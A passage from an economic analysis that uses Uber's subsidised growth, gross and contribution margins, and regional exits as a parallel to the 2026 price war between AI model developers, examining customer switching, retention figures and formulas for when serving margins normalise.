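| Excess incentives, in cost of revenue | $0 | $1 |
| Left before other costs | $2 | −$1 |

Incentives first reduce revenue, and only any excess over revenue appears as a cost. A company with equal numbers of these two kinds of trip would have a gross margin of 50% before its other costs, even though it lost money on half of them. The margin would fall to zero only if the company ran two subsidised trips for every ordinary one.

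Uber measured the excess cumulatively for each driver, so a driver who had brought in enough revenue in the past could receive more than the fare on later trips without adding to cost of revenue.

Some rider discounts also reduced revenue, but Uber booked others as marketing. Suppose it gives a $2 marketing discount on the ordinary trip. The rider pays $8 and the driver receives $8, so Uber keeps nothing. It still reports $2 of revenue, and its gross margin doesn't change. AI companies likewise keep the cost of serving free users out of their gross margins when they count it as marketing.

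In 2018, Uber's marketing expense included $1.4 billion of discounts, promotions, refunds and credits, plus $136 million paid to drivers for recruiting other drivers. Counting all of this as cost of revenue instead would reduce the 2018 gross margin from 50% to 36%. The same change would reduce the 2016 figure from 42% to 22%.

Uber's reported gross margin stayed at 38% or more from 2019 to 2024. It was lower in the later years partly because Uber began recording full fares as revenue in some markets, including the United Kingdom.

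### Losses on trips in contested markets

Contribution margin is a better guide to Uber's subsidies. Uber calculates it for rides and food delivery by subtracting their marketing, support and other direct costs. Some of those costs don't vary with each trip, so this is a stricter measure than what one more trip adds to profit.

| Period | Uber's contribution margin | Contribution per trip |
|---|---|---|
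| 2016 | −24% | −$0.42 |
| 2017 | 0% | $0.00 |
| 2018 | 9% | $0.17 |
| First quarter of 2018 | 17.9% | $0.38 |
| First quarter of 2019 | −4.5% | −$0.08 |

The amounts per trip are calculated from Uber's margins, adjusted revenue and number of trips. The margins for the two quarters come from a results release by Uber (2019).

Over a year, stronger competition, including in the United States, turned an average gain of 38 cents a trip into a loss of 8 cents. Margins also varied widely between countries, with estimates for Uber's five largest ranging from minus 10% to 54% in the first quarter of 2019.

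Uber's gross margin was far worse in South-East Asia, at minus 180%. In the part of 2018 before it sold its business there, it had revenue of $10 million and a cost of revenue of $28 million, and it spent another $60 million on marketing. In Russia and neighbouring countries, its gross margin was minus 75%, on revenue of $4 million and a cost of revenue of $7 million.

These are the closest parallels to selling inference below its serving cost, but the percentages overstate the loss because incentives had already reduced revenue. For example, if riders in South-East Asia had paid $50 million in fares, the same $18 million shortfall would have been 36% of fares.

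The subsidies in these two regions lasted for years. In both 2016 and 2017, excess incentives and payments for recruiting drivers exceeded Uber's entire revenue there by about $50 million.

### More drivers, shorter waits

Uber expected that losing money would give it an advantage in each city. More drivers mean shorter waits, which attract more riders. Drivers then spend less time without a passenger, so they can earn more per hour even if fares fall, and this attracts more drivers. Uber wrote that it might accept a negative margin until it was large enough to cut incentives, and that the operator with the larger network would generally have the higher margin.

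The advantage is local, since extra drivers in Chicago don't shorten a wait in Boston. A rival can therefore build up one city at a time.

The advantage also shrinks as a city fills with drivers. If idle drivers are scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest one falls with the square root of their number. If 100 idle drivers give an average wait of eight minutes, 400 give a wait of four minutes and 1,600 give a wait of two. A company four times the size of its rival saves riders four minutes when the two have 400 and 100 idle drivers, but only two minutes when they have 1,600 and 400. In late 2018, Uber's average wait was already five minutes.

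Riders and drivers can also use both apps. *A Theory of Multihoming in Rideshare Competition* (Bryan and Gans, 2019) models platforms that compete on fares and waiting times. When only riders use both apps, two competing platforms keep fewer drivers idle than a monopoly would. When drivers use both as well, neither platform wants to pay for idle drivers, because its rival gets part of the benefit. The paper does not estimate these effects in real cities, but its model helps explain why subsidising drivers may not produce a lasting lead.

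Uber's own warnings to investors were similar. It described switching costs as low, and acknowledged that smaller competitors might overcome its network effects.

### The United States, where Lyft survived

Uber's main American rival, Lyft, gained share during the years of heavy subsidies. Lyft's prospectus put its share of the US market at 22% in December 2016 and 39% in December 2018.

Some of this was Uber's fault. A campaign in early 2017 urged people to delete the app, and allegations of harassment and discrimination at the company followed. But Uber also lost market share in most of its regions in 2018, which it blamed partly on competitors' subsidies that it felt it had to match.

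Uber became profitable without eliminating Lyft, which had listed its shares shortly before Uber did and was still competing with it. It's hard to say how profitable Uber's American rides were when it listed. Stratechery's *Uber Questions* points out that Uber reported $6.148 billion of revenue for the United States and Canada without separating rides from food delivery, which made a direct comparison with Lyft impossible.

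### China, Russia and South-East Asia

In three other regions, Uber ended its price war by handing its business to the local leader in return for shares.

| Region | Deal | What Uber received |
|---|---|---|
| China | Sale to Didi, August 2016 | 18.8% of Didi, worth about $6.0 billion |
| Russia and neighbouring countries | Joint venture with Yandex, February 2018 | 38% of the venture, worth $1.4 billion |
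| South-East Asia | Sale to Grab, March 2018 | 30% of Grab, worth $2.3 billion |

Of these regions, Uber had lost the most in China, including $1.1 billion in 2015. In 2016 it recorded a $4.4 billion gain on the sale of its Chinese business, but its total income from China that year was $2.9 billion, so the business must have lost about $1.5 billion in the seven months before the sale. The other two regions together reduced Uber's net income by $837 million from 2016 until Uber sold its businesses there.

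Uber received stock worth about $9.7 billion after losing roughly $3.5 billion. The subsidies seem to have given it bargaining power, because a rival that bought Uber out no longer had to match them. Uber did earn a return on the market share it had bought, but by selling that market share rather than by charging more for rides.

However, most of the return was unrealised and depended on how investors valued companies that were also spending heavily to win customers. In 2022 Uber recorded losses of about $7 billion on its investments in other companies, and in the third quarter of 2026 it recorded another $476 million in losses.

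Under the deals, Uber agreed to stay out of China until August 2023 and Russia until February 2025, but Didi and the Yandex venture could still compete with it elsewhere. Didi soon spent heavily to win customers in Latin America.

In March 2019, Uber agreed to buy Careem, a competitor in 115 cities in the Middle East, for about $3.1 billion. This was close to John McGee's advice to buy a rival instead of fighting it.

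### Fares in Singapore after the Grab deal

Singapore offers the clearest evidence of higher prices after a competitor left. In September 2018 the country's competition commission found that Grab's fares after promotions had risen by 10% to 15% since its deal with Uber. Grab then had about 80% of the market. The commission also found that Uber would not have left Singapore so soon without the deal. It fined the two companies about S$13 million in total and ordered Grab to stop tying drivers to its service.

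The price increase that economists worry about did happen, but most of the benefit went to Grab. Uber had a claim on it only as a shareholder, owning an estimated 23% of Grab by the end of 2018. If a S$10 fare rose by S$1.50 and all of the increase became profit, Uber's share would be about 35 cents.

The opening didn't last long. Gojek, an Indonesian competitor, began offering rides in Singapore before the end of the year.

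### Where the profit came from

Uber could improve its financial result by keeping more of each fare, spending less on marketing and discounts, or spreading its other costs over more trips. We can compare the three by expressing each as a share of gross bookings. The 2024 figures are based on Uber's annual report.

| Share of gross bookings | 2016 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 8.0% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
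| Sales and marketing | 7.9% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Support, research, administration and depreciation | 15.2% | 11.0% | 6.3% |
| Operating result | −15.0% | −6.0% | 1.7% |

The operating result improved by about 17 percentage points in eight years. Higher gross profit contributed less than 3 points, lower marketing about 5, and the other costs about 9. Uber's gross profit per dollar of bookings was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2018, when the company was losing $3 billion a year.

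#### Take rate and fares

Uber kept a larger share of what riders paid in 2017 than in 2016. Its revenue from rides rose from 18% of bookings to 21%. About 1.5 points of the increase came from booking fees, which Uber introduced around the world, and 1.2 points came from driver incentives growing more slowly than bookings.

But the take rate can rise without any increase in profit. Booking fees brought in an extra $1.2 billion in 2017, while insurance for rides cost an extra $1.3 billion.

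A recent fall in revenue relative to bookings is equally hard to interpret. In the third quarter of 2026, bookings grew by 20% and revenue by only 10%, yet operating profit rose by 30%. The ratio of revenue to bookings can change when Uber starts or stops recording full fares as revenue in a market, even if the amount it keeps stays the same.

The average booking also rose, from $9.54 per trip in 2018 to about $14.60 in the third quarter of 2026. This is weak evidence of higher fares, because the increase also reflects inflation and a larger share of food orders, which tend to cost more than rides.

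#### Delivery and advertising

Rides were making money before the pandemic on a narrower measure. Uber (2020) reported adjusted earnings of $742 million from rides in the last quarter of 2019, excluding interest, tax, depreciation, share-based pay and the company's central costs. Delivery was weaker. In early 2019, excess driver incentives took up about 55% of delivery revenue, compared with less than 1% for rides.

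Uber's example of a food order shows why. The customer pays $4 for delivery, but the driver receives $6. Uber covers the $2 difference from the $4.50 it keeps from the restaurant, which leaves $2.50 before other costs. Uber can sustain a low delivery fee in this case because the restaurant pays for it, whereas in South-East Asia investors had to.

The pandemic made delivery much larger. In the second quarter of 2020, Uber reported that ride revenue had fallen 67% from a year earlier and delivery revenue had grown 103%. Delivery bookings rose from $7.9 billion in 2018 to about $75 billion in 2024, an increase that made up more than half of the growth in Uber's total bookings. In *Uber Earnings*, Szumski (2026) thinks delivery's strong growth eases some of the concerns about rides.

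More orders also gave Uber more space to sell advertising. In 2024 Uber said its advertising revenue was more than $1 billion a year. If 70% of that was profit, advertising provided about a quarter of the year's operating profit.

#### Cost cuts and exits

Uber also cut costs directly. After large job cuts, it recorded $382 million of restructuring and related charges in the second quarter of 2020. It later handed its self-driving unit to Aurora. Self-driving cars and other technology programmes had cost $457 million in 2018, equal to 15% of that year's operating loss.

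Leaving unprofitable regions helped only a little. Uber's operating losses there in early 2018 were about $130 million, compared with $3.0 billion for the whole company. China matters more to Uber's history, but the operating results in the table exclude Uber's losses there.

### Driver pay

Uber's drivers had reason to think the improvement came at their expense. In 2023, Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which adjusts both the fare and the driver's pay for each trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) used data on 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers to compare the periods before and after the change.

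Uber's median share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%, and on some trips it was more than half. Drivers' average hourly pay before fuel and other costs fell from more than £22 to just over £19, adjusted for inflation. Drivers also spent more time waiting for work.

If Uber's share of a £20 fare rises from 25% to 29%, Uber gets £5.80 instead of £5.00, a 16% increase, and the driver gets about 5% less. Hourly pay fell by more than that, so longer waits or changes in fares must also have reduced it.

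An extra 4% of fares is a lot for a company that keeps 2.3% of bookings as operating profit. On all of Uber's bookings in the third quarter of 2026, a 4% gain would have been $2.4 billion, well above its operating profit. But the drivers in the study volunteered their data and may not be typical even of drivers in Britain. Comparing two periods also can't separate the effect of the new pricing from the effects of other changes, such as an increase in the number of drivers.

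### Horan's critique

The transport analyst Hubert Horan has long argued that Uber was no more efficient than the taxi companies it displaced. In *Can Uber Ever Deliver?* (2016), he attributed its growth to investors' subsidies and saw no way for it to make a profit in a competitive market. If he was right, Uber could become profitable only by using market power to raise fares or cut drivers' pay.

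In 2016, Uber's customers paid about $19.5 billion, net of the discounts it booked as marketing, and its operating loss was $3.0 billion. Customers therefore covered about 87% of the total cost outside China, including drivers' pay. By 2018 they covered about 94%. Horan's best-known figure is much lower: passengers paid only 41% of the cost of their trips in the year to September 2015. He compared revenue of $1.4 billion with total costs of $3.4 billion, but that revenue excluded the part of the fare that went to drivers, and the costs excluded drivers' pay. Including both makes the subsidy a much smaller share of the cost.

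A 13% subsidy is still large in a business with thin margins, and the subsidy was much larger in some places. But 13% was small enough for higher fares, lower overheads and fewer promotions to close the gap. A 59% subsidy would have required fares to more than double.

Horan was right to emphasise drivers' pay, and the Oxford results support him. Uber's accounts fit his explanation less well, because gross profit didn't rise as a share of bookings between 2018 and 2024. Uber may have spent what it gained from drivers on insurance, or the growth of delivery may have hidden a higher margin on rides. In either case, spreading overheads over eight times as many bookings as in 2016 made a larger measurable difference to the operating result.

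### How much of the profit came from bought market share

Uber's subsidies helped it grow, and growth spread its overheads over more bookings. Lower overheads relative to bookings account for about 53% of the improvement between 2016 and 2024, and rides provided about 45% of the growth in bookings over that time. If the subsidies caused all the growth in rides, they explain about a quarter of the improvement, which is a rough upper limit on their contribution.

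Lower marketing costs account for another 31%. The total comes to a little over half if Uber could spend less only because it had already won its markets. The true figure is probably well below that, because rides would have grown somewhat without subsidies and delivery attracted its own customers. Uber also expected to spend less on incentives if its competitors began to pursue profits, which they could do without leaving the market.

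A company can profit from growth without earning back what the growth cost. Uber's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $5.6 billion a year. At that rate, it would need between five and six years to match the $31 billion it lost from 2014 to 2022. With 10% annual interest, those losses would have grown to about $44 billion by the end of 2022, and interest on that amount would be $4.4 billion a year.

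## Whether AI customers stay when prices change

A discount pays off only if the customers it attracts stay after it ends. Uber's riders could compare two apps before every trip, but the app with more drivers nearby offered a shorter wait, which gave riders a reason to use it at full price. AI customers have other reasons to stay, which differ in strength for developers buying tokens, large firms and people using free chatbots.

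### What holds riders and AI customers

| Possible tie | Ride-hailing | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's use | More drivers, so shorter waits | Little direct benefit to the customer |
| Tools and habits | A saved card and address | Prompts, tests and coding tools built around one model |
| Stored memory | Almost none, since each trip is separate | Past conversations, preferences and instructions |
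| Security approval | None for most riders | A review before a firm sends its data to a new supplier |
| Contracts | None for most riders | Minimum spending in return for a discount |
| Bundling | Food delivery in the same app | Models sold with cloud services or office software |

Having more users doesn't make Claude's answers better, and heavy use may slow them down when chips are scarce. Busy servers cost less per token to run, but customers benefit only if the seller lowers its price.

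The other barriers to switching are stronger in AI than in ride-hailing, though several are easy to overcome. Sacra lists memory, projects and reusable instructions among Claude's features. A user who leaves has to set these up again, but much of the material is ordinary text that a rival's model can also read. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to a company's tools and data, also makes those connections easier to reuse with another model.

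A firm that buys AI models through a cloud company doesn't have to negotiate with a new supplier. But the cloud company can sell competing models under the same arrangement, so this ties the customer more closely to the cloud company than to the model's developer. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says Anthropic still needs to create switching costs by becoming part of how its customers work.

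### The price cuts of July to September 2026

The price war tested whether these ties would keep customers from leaving. The table follows Woolf's timeline and gives prices per million tokens. Where a company released a new model, the first price is for the previous model.

| Date | Change | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 → $0.20 | $6.00 → $1.20 | $0.10 → $0.02 |
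| 10 August | Anthropic makes Sonnet 5's launch price permanent | $2 | $10 | $0.20 |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | $5 → $4 | $30 → $20 | $0.50 → $0.40 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $1.00 → $0.25 |
| 22 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol | $4 → $2 | $20 → $10 | $0.40 → $0.20 |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 | $5 → $4 | $25 → $20 | $0.50 → $0.20 |
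| 29 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.20 → $0.10 |

Developers often wait months before cutting a model's price. OpenAI first cut GPT-5.6's price only three weeks after launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

Anthropic followed the usual practice of launching Sonnet 5 at a low introductory price, and planned to raise it to $3 for input and $15 for output on 1 September. It dropped the increase 11 days after OpenAI cut the price of Luna. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) quotes the statement in Anthropic's price list that the increase "will not occur".

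We can compare the main models by the price of one agent request with 142,000 input tokens, 95% of them cached, and 444 output tokens. In early September it cost 11.4 cents with Anthropic's Opus 5 and 9.1 cents with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By the end of the month it cost 6.4 cents with Opus 5.5 and 3.2 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic had cut its price by 44%, yet OpenAI's model went from 20% cheaper than Anthropic's to 50% cheaper. The real gap may differ, because the two models can use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

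### Lower costs or competition

Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were passing on savings. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that with Opus 5.5 it was "passing these efficiency savings on to our customers". OpenAI attributed the price of its new models to "improvements in caching and inference".

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives more detail about the July cut. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the software that runs on the chips, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%, and that Sol's experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

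Together, these two gains would lower the cost of a token by about 30%. If Luna benefited as much as Sol, passing on the whole saving would have cut its price by 30% if OpenAI had been selling it at cost, and by less if OpenAI had been making a profit on it. The rest of the 80% cut had to come out of OpenAI's margin. For the new price to cover Luna's serving cost, the gross margin at the old price must have been at least 71%. OpenAI also mentions years of earlier improvements, but most of those presumably came before it set the original price in June.

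Competition explains the size of the July cut better than lower costs do. Woolf notes that OpenAI published a chart of quality against cost per task, on which Luna at its old price would have lost to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. Competition also fits the timing of the later cuts. Two releases came within hours of each other, and a discount on GPT-5.6 Sol was due to end after three months, which a lasting fall in costs wouldn't explain.

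Lower costs are a better explanation for Opus 5.5's price, since Anthropic said the model needs less computing than Opus 5. But a company without close rivals could have kept more of the saving. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate card company Ramp, told Nolan that the price war was making it harder for both developers to profit from AI.

PitchBook argues that the lowest prices in the market are below serving cost and that lenders are funding the gap. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's gross margin of about 86% in the third quarter, although its largest price cuts came near the end of that quarter. PitchBook's claim may be true of some competitors' cheapest models.

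### Developers who buy by the token

Companies that put AI models into their own software can switch providers fastest. Parekh writes that Replit had planned to stay with Anthropic, but Anthropic would extend an earlier discount only if Replit committed to spending more. OpenAI offered more than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year, and Replit moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI. Replit changed the code in hours and moved its products in a few days.

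A 30% discount on $100 million a year is worth about $82,000 a day. If ten engineers had spent a week on the switch, at $6,000 each, the discount would have repaid the $60,000 cost in less than a day. Replit could switch back to Anthropic or Google just as cheaply.

The code-review company CodeRabbit, which spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, told The Information that OpenAI had become its main supplier. Six months earlier, it bought mostly from Anthropic. Parekh adds that OpenAI halved the price of its new models for customers who use them through gateways such as OpenRouter and Vercel. OpenRouter said that more of its customers chose OpenAI after the price cut.

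These companies also switch suppliers for reasons other than price. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Since its purchase by SpaceX, Cursor has moved business away from Anthropic, partly to SpaceX's own Grok models.

#### Using several models at once

Larger buyers normally use several competing models. In Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), most applications with at least a million requests used 11 or more models, while the smallest mostly used one. In an earlier edition, *AI Gateway production index* (2026), high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average, and buyers of open-weight models showed "no loyalty to specific labs".

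These figures probably overstate how often companies switch between developers. People who sign up for a gateway are likely to want several models, and some of the 11 may come from the same developer. But the figures suggest that the buyers with the most to spend already have alternatives running.

Developers seem to stay with the best model for difficult tasks but switch readily between providers for easy, low-cost ones. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of tokens on Vercel rose from under 1% to 17% in May 2026, while its share of spending stayed near 1%. In the same month, Anthropic's share of spending rose from 61% to 65%, and it had 70% to 80% of spending on coding agents and other work where mistakes are serious.

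#### Prices and total spending

On Vercel, prices rose in the spring and fell once the price war began. The June and July figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Average price per token | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| May | Up almost 20% | Up 43% |
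| June | Flat | Up 27% |
| July | Down 13.6% | Up 37% |

*Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the price fell another 23.2% in August. That left it about 22% below April's level. The index was later 57% below April's level, so the price must have dropped by around 44% after August, as the cheaper September models came into use.

The average price per token fell even more on OpenRouter, by 84% from early January to late November. Customers bought 52 times as many paid tokens and spent 8.4 times as much (OpenRouter, *State of AI 2026*, 2026). Much of the fall came from changes in what customers bought. Open-weight models' share of all tokens rose from 31% in early December 2025 to 78% a year later, and agents sent far more cached input. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending.

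When spending grows that quickly, every developer can cut prices and still take in more money. That growth may be ending. Spending on OpenRouter hasn't kept pace with usage since early October. Growth in AI spending in Ramp's data fell from 42% in July to 1.5% across August and September, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report. If total spending stops growing, a developer can increase its revenue only by taking it from other developers.

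Market share bought from these customers therefore doesn't look durable. The seller in the earlier example, which loses $100 on each new customer, needs a yearly contribution of $83 if 60% of customers stay each year, but $267 if only 30% stay. OpenAI may still profit from Replit's business if the discounted price covers its serving cost, but it can't count on keeping Replit at a higher price.

### Large firms and their contracts

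Large firms have more ties to a supplier, but some have moved a lot of work to another within months. In May 2026, Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work of several hundred engineers at Rippling, a human resources software company, and OpenAI's did 16%. By October, Anthropic's share had fallen to 18% and OpenAI's had risen to 52%, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*. Rippling's chief executive said the company wanted to cut costs and found OpenAI cheaper.

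Parekh describes three other offers from the same report:

- OpenAI offered DataCamp, a training company, 40% off its models on condition that DataCamp used Codex instead of Claude Code. This uses a discount on tokens to change the tool that engineers work with every day, which may be harder to reverse than a choice of model.
- Atomicwork, which automates IT support, is training new engineers on Codex with the help of free credits from OpenAI and from a venture firm that invests in OpenAI. It still expects to spend about $2 million on Claude Code this year, compared with almost $300,000 on Codex.
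- A US bank doubled its ChatGPT accounts to 500 for the same total of roughly $40,000 a year. It now pays less than $7 a month for each account, instead of the usual $20 or more. The bank had begun moving some work to Claude.

The deal may have kept the bank as a customer, but OpenAI now has to serve twice as many accounts for the same revenue. A firm can also change suppliers gradually. At Atomicwork, existing engineers keep using the tool they know while new ones learn a different one.

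Contracts give Anthropic little protection against losing customers. Kahn reports that many of its agreements let customers use less or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet recorded, up from $10.8 billion in June. That is about 75 days of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Over the following 12 months, Anthropic owes $69.8 billion for computing capacity and related commitments.

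Anthropic is trying to keep customers by offering lower token prices to firms that accept multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts discourage switching because a firm that has promised to spend $10 million with Anthropic saves nothing by sending work to a cheaper rival until it has spent that amount.

But the protection and Anthropic's usual discount both end when the customer reaches the limit, so the price rises just as the customer becomes free to go elsewhere. Parekh reports that OpenAI gives customers the rest of the month and one more month to negotiate before it charges list price, while the big cloud companies typically continue the discount for the whole term. Anthropic could be strict while it had more demand than capacity, but the policy will be riskier if capacity becomes plentiful.

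Software companies are competing for the same budgets. Amazon, Microsoft, Figma and Workday have offered new discounts on their AI products as customers become choosier, according to The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI*.

### What Anthropic's retention figures measure

Anthropic's customers seem very loyal, judging by its accounts. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, whereas PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had conservatively estimated 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, so the company kept growing despite departures like Replit's.

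Retention measures how much customers spend, so rapid growth in their total use can hide a supplier's loss of share. Rippling gave Anthropic 57% of its coding work in May and 18% by October. If Rippling's total coding work grew by a factor of 3.2, Anthropic did as much of it in October as in May. If the total grew more, Rippling could appear in the retention figure as a growing customer.

The comparison also starts from a year earlier, when many firms had only begun to use coding agents. Most of the growth since then came before OpenAI's large discounts. A better test would compare the same customers' spending in late 2026 and the first half of 2027, once the easy growth from that low base is over.

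Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which was less than 4% of third-quarter revenue. But the quarter included only 30 days of Fable 5.1's cheaper cached input and nine days of Opus 5.5. If all of the $600 million came from those 30 days, the same cuts would reduce revenue by about $1.8 billion over a full quarter, or 11%. The full-quarter effect could be smaller, because some of the reduction probably came from Sonnet 5, which was sold at its low price throughout the quarter, or larger, because the Opus cut had barely started.

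The estimate covers the effect of Anthropic's own price cuts, but not how much business moved to OpenAI because of OpenAI's lower prices. Other data suggest that the amount was significant. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to Ramp figures in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). By late October, Parekh described the two as about even in Ramp's spending data.

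### Uber as an AI customer

Uber shows how a large customer can reduce its bill without leaving its supplier. It had used up its entire 2026 budget for Claude Code by April, according to *Uber's tech chief says the AI 'tokenmaxxing' era is ending* (Stanciuc, 2026). "Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible on the assumption that more use creates more value. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said he could not yet see a link between higher AI spending and successful new features.

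The company kept using agents but changed how it paid for them. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, lists the main measures:

- Uber sends small tasks to cheaper models.
- It limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, even on models that accept a million.
- Engineers can see the running cost of a session while they work.
- It keeps cached text for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often pause for longer than that.

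The session limit saves money because an agent rereads the conversation at every step. At Opus 5's price for cached input, each rereading costs 20 cents with 400,000 tokens of context and 50 cents with a million. Keeping the cache for longer avoids processing the conversation again at full price after a break. Reprocessing 142,000 tokens would cost 71 cents, while reading them from the cache would cost 7 cents plus any extra charge for the longer storage.

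By August, Uber's weekly agent requests had grown 9.4-fold since February, but its total AI spending had been stable since April. The cost of 1,000 requests to the same model had fallen by nearly 34% from its April peak, and the cost of a session had fallen by 52% from its June peak. The 34% fall came entirely before the September price cuts and excludes what Uber saved by moving work to cheaper models.

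A supplier could keep Uber as a customer for years and still earn a third less from each request. Other buyers have strong reasons to copy these measures. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs the appliance company Mill, described the risk of firms switching to cheaper models as "existential".

Market share gained through discounts looks only moderately more durable among large firms than among resellers. Security reviews, staff habits and minimum-spending contracts make a large firm unlikely to drop a supplier completely, but it can still move its next project to another supplier, train new staff on another tool or send routine work to a cheaper model. OpenAI's gains are most likely to last where the discount also gets a firm's engineers using Codex, and least likely to last where the firm changed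 only the model behind a tool it already used.

### Consumers

Most consumers pay nothing, so the price war hardly affected them. When OpenAI cut Luna's price in July, it left subscription fees and allowances unchanged, although each use of Luna or Terra took up less of the allowance. Anthropic also raised usage limits when it released Opus 5.5. Subscribers got more for their money, but these changes did not show whether they would leave if fees rose.

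ChatGPT has a large lead in consumer use. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research company Emarketer that 36.6% of American internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, compared with 27.4% for Gemini and 5.4% for Claude. Some people may use more than one chatbot, but these figures don't show how many. Claude's small share shows that success with businesses doesn't automatically attract consumers.

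Habit and stored conversations may keep consumers with a chatbot even when switching would save them a few dollars. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes has little reason to compare models, whereas a company with a $10 million bill can pay staff to do it. Google's main way to win consumers is to put Gemini in products they already use: Search, Android and Chrome. Sacra reports that Gemini passed a billion monthly users in August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users.

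ChatGPT's consumer share therefore looks the most durable of the three, but OpenAI gained it mostly by offering a free service, and staying with a free service is weak evidence that users would pay. Uber's riders at least paid part of the fare during the subsidised years. Consumers who face tighter limits or more adverts on ChatGPT can open Gemini for free, so OpenAI may keep its users without earning much more from each of them.

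## When margins could normalise, and what the dates depend on

How soon a seller's gross margin normalises depends on how far serving cost exceeds its target share of revenue and how quickly that cost falls relative to price.

### A formula for the date

Suppose serving cost is k times revenue today, and the seller wants it to be s times revenue. If cost falls relative to price by a factor f each year, the number of years needed is:

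t = ln(k ÷ s) ÷ ln(f)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A gross margin of minus 94%, which Anthropic had in 2024, means that k is 1.94. If f is 3, the seller breaks even (s = 1) after about 0.6 years and reaches a 60% margin (s = 0.4) after about 1.4 years.

| Yearly fall in cost relative to price (f) | Years to a 0% margin | Years to 40% | Years to 60% | Years to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
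| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 10.2 |
| 1 | Never | Never | Never | Never |

If cost falls to a third in a year and price falls to a half, f is only 1.5. If both fall to a third each year, f is 1 and margins never normalise.

Anthropic's later results allow a rough test. Kahn reports that the company's cost of revenue rose by 135% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its revenue rose by 1,300%. Revenue per dollar of cost therefore rose about sixfold, so f was about 6. The same figures imply a gross margin of about 12% in the first half of 2025.

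| Gross margin | f = 2 | f = 3 | Implied by the prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | −15% | 15% | about 12% |
| Spring 2026 | 42% | 72% | 85% |

Both predictions start from minus 94% in the middle of 2024. A forecast with f = 3 would have been nearly right for the first year and too pessimistic for the second. The margin then almost stopped improving, because cost of revenue was about the same share of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as in the first half. A constant f is useful for comparing assumptions, but companies' costs and prices don't change that steadily.

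### When subscribers use more for the same fee

On a flat-rate plan, growth in use cancels some of the fall in cost. If the fee doesn't change:

ln(f) = ln(fall in cost per token) − ln(growth in tokens per subscriber)

In the earlier example, the heaviest users of the $200 plan gave it a gross margin of minus 33.5%. Suppose the cost per token falls to a third of its previous level each year.

| Yearly growth in use per subscriber | f | Months to break even | Months to a 50% margin |
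|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 9 | 29 |
| 2.5 times | 1.2 | 19 | 65 |
| 3 times | 1 | Never | Never |
| 4 times | 0.75 | Never, and the loss grows | Never |

An allowance eventually stops this growth, because use can't rise once every subscriber reaches the limit. After that, each fall in cost widens the margin. But use can grow again if competition makes the seller enlarge the allowance, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

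### How past forecasts turned out

The developers know their own costs far better than outsiders do, but they have still made large mistakes about their margins a year ahead.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gross margin in 2025 | 46% | 33% |
| Anthropic's gross margin in 2025 | 50% | about 40% |
| Anthropic's gross margin by 2027 | above 70% | 85% by the first half of 2026 |
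| Anthropic's compute per dollar of revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $0.56 | $0.48 |
| OpenAI's cash burn in 2026 | about $25 billion | about $45 billion, on its latest forecast |

OpenAI's margin forecast for 2025 required f to be about 1.1, but it was about 0.9, so serving cost rose faster than revenue. Revenue still beat OpenAI's target that year (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), which fits the company's explanation that it had to buy extra capacity at the last minute.

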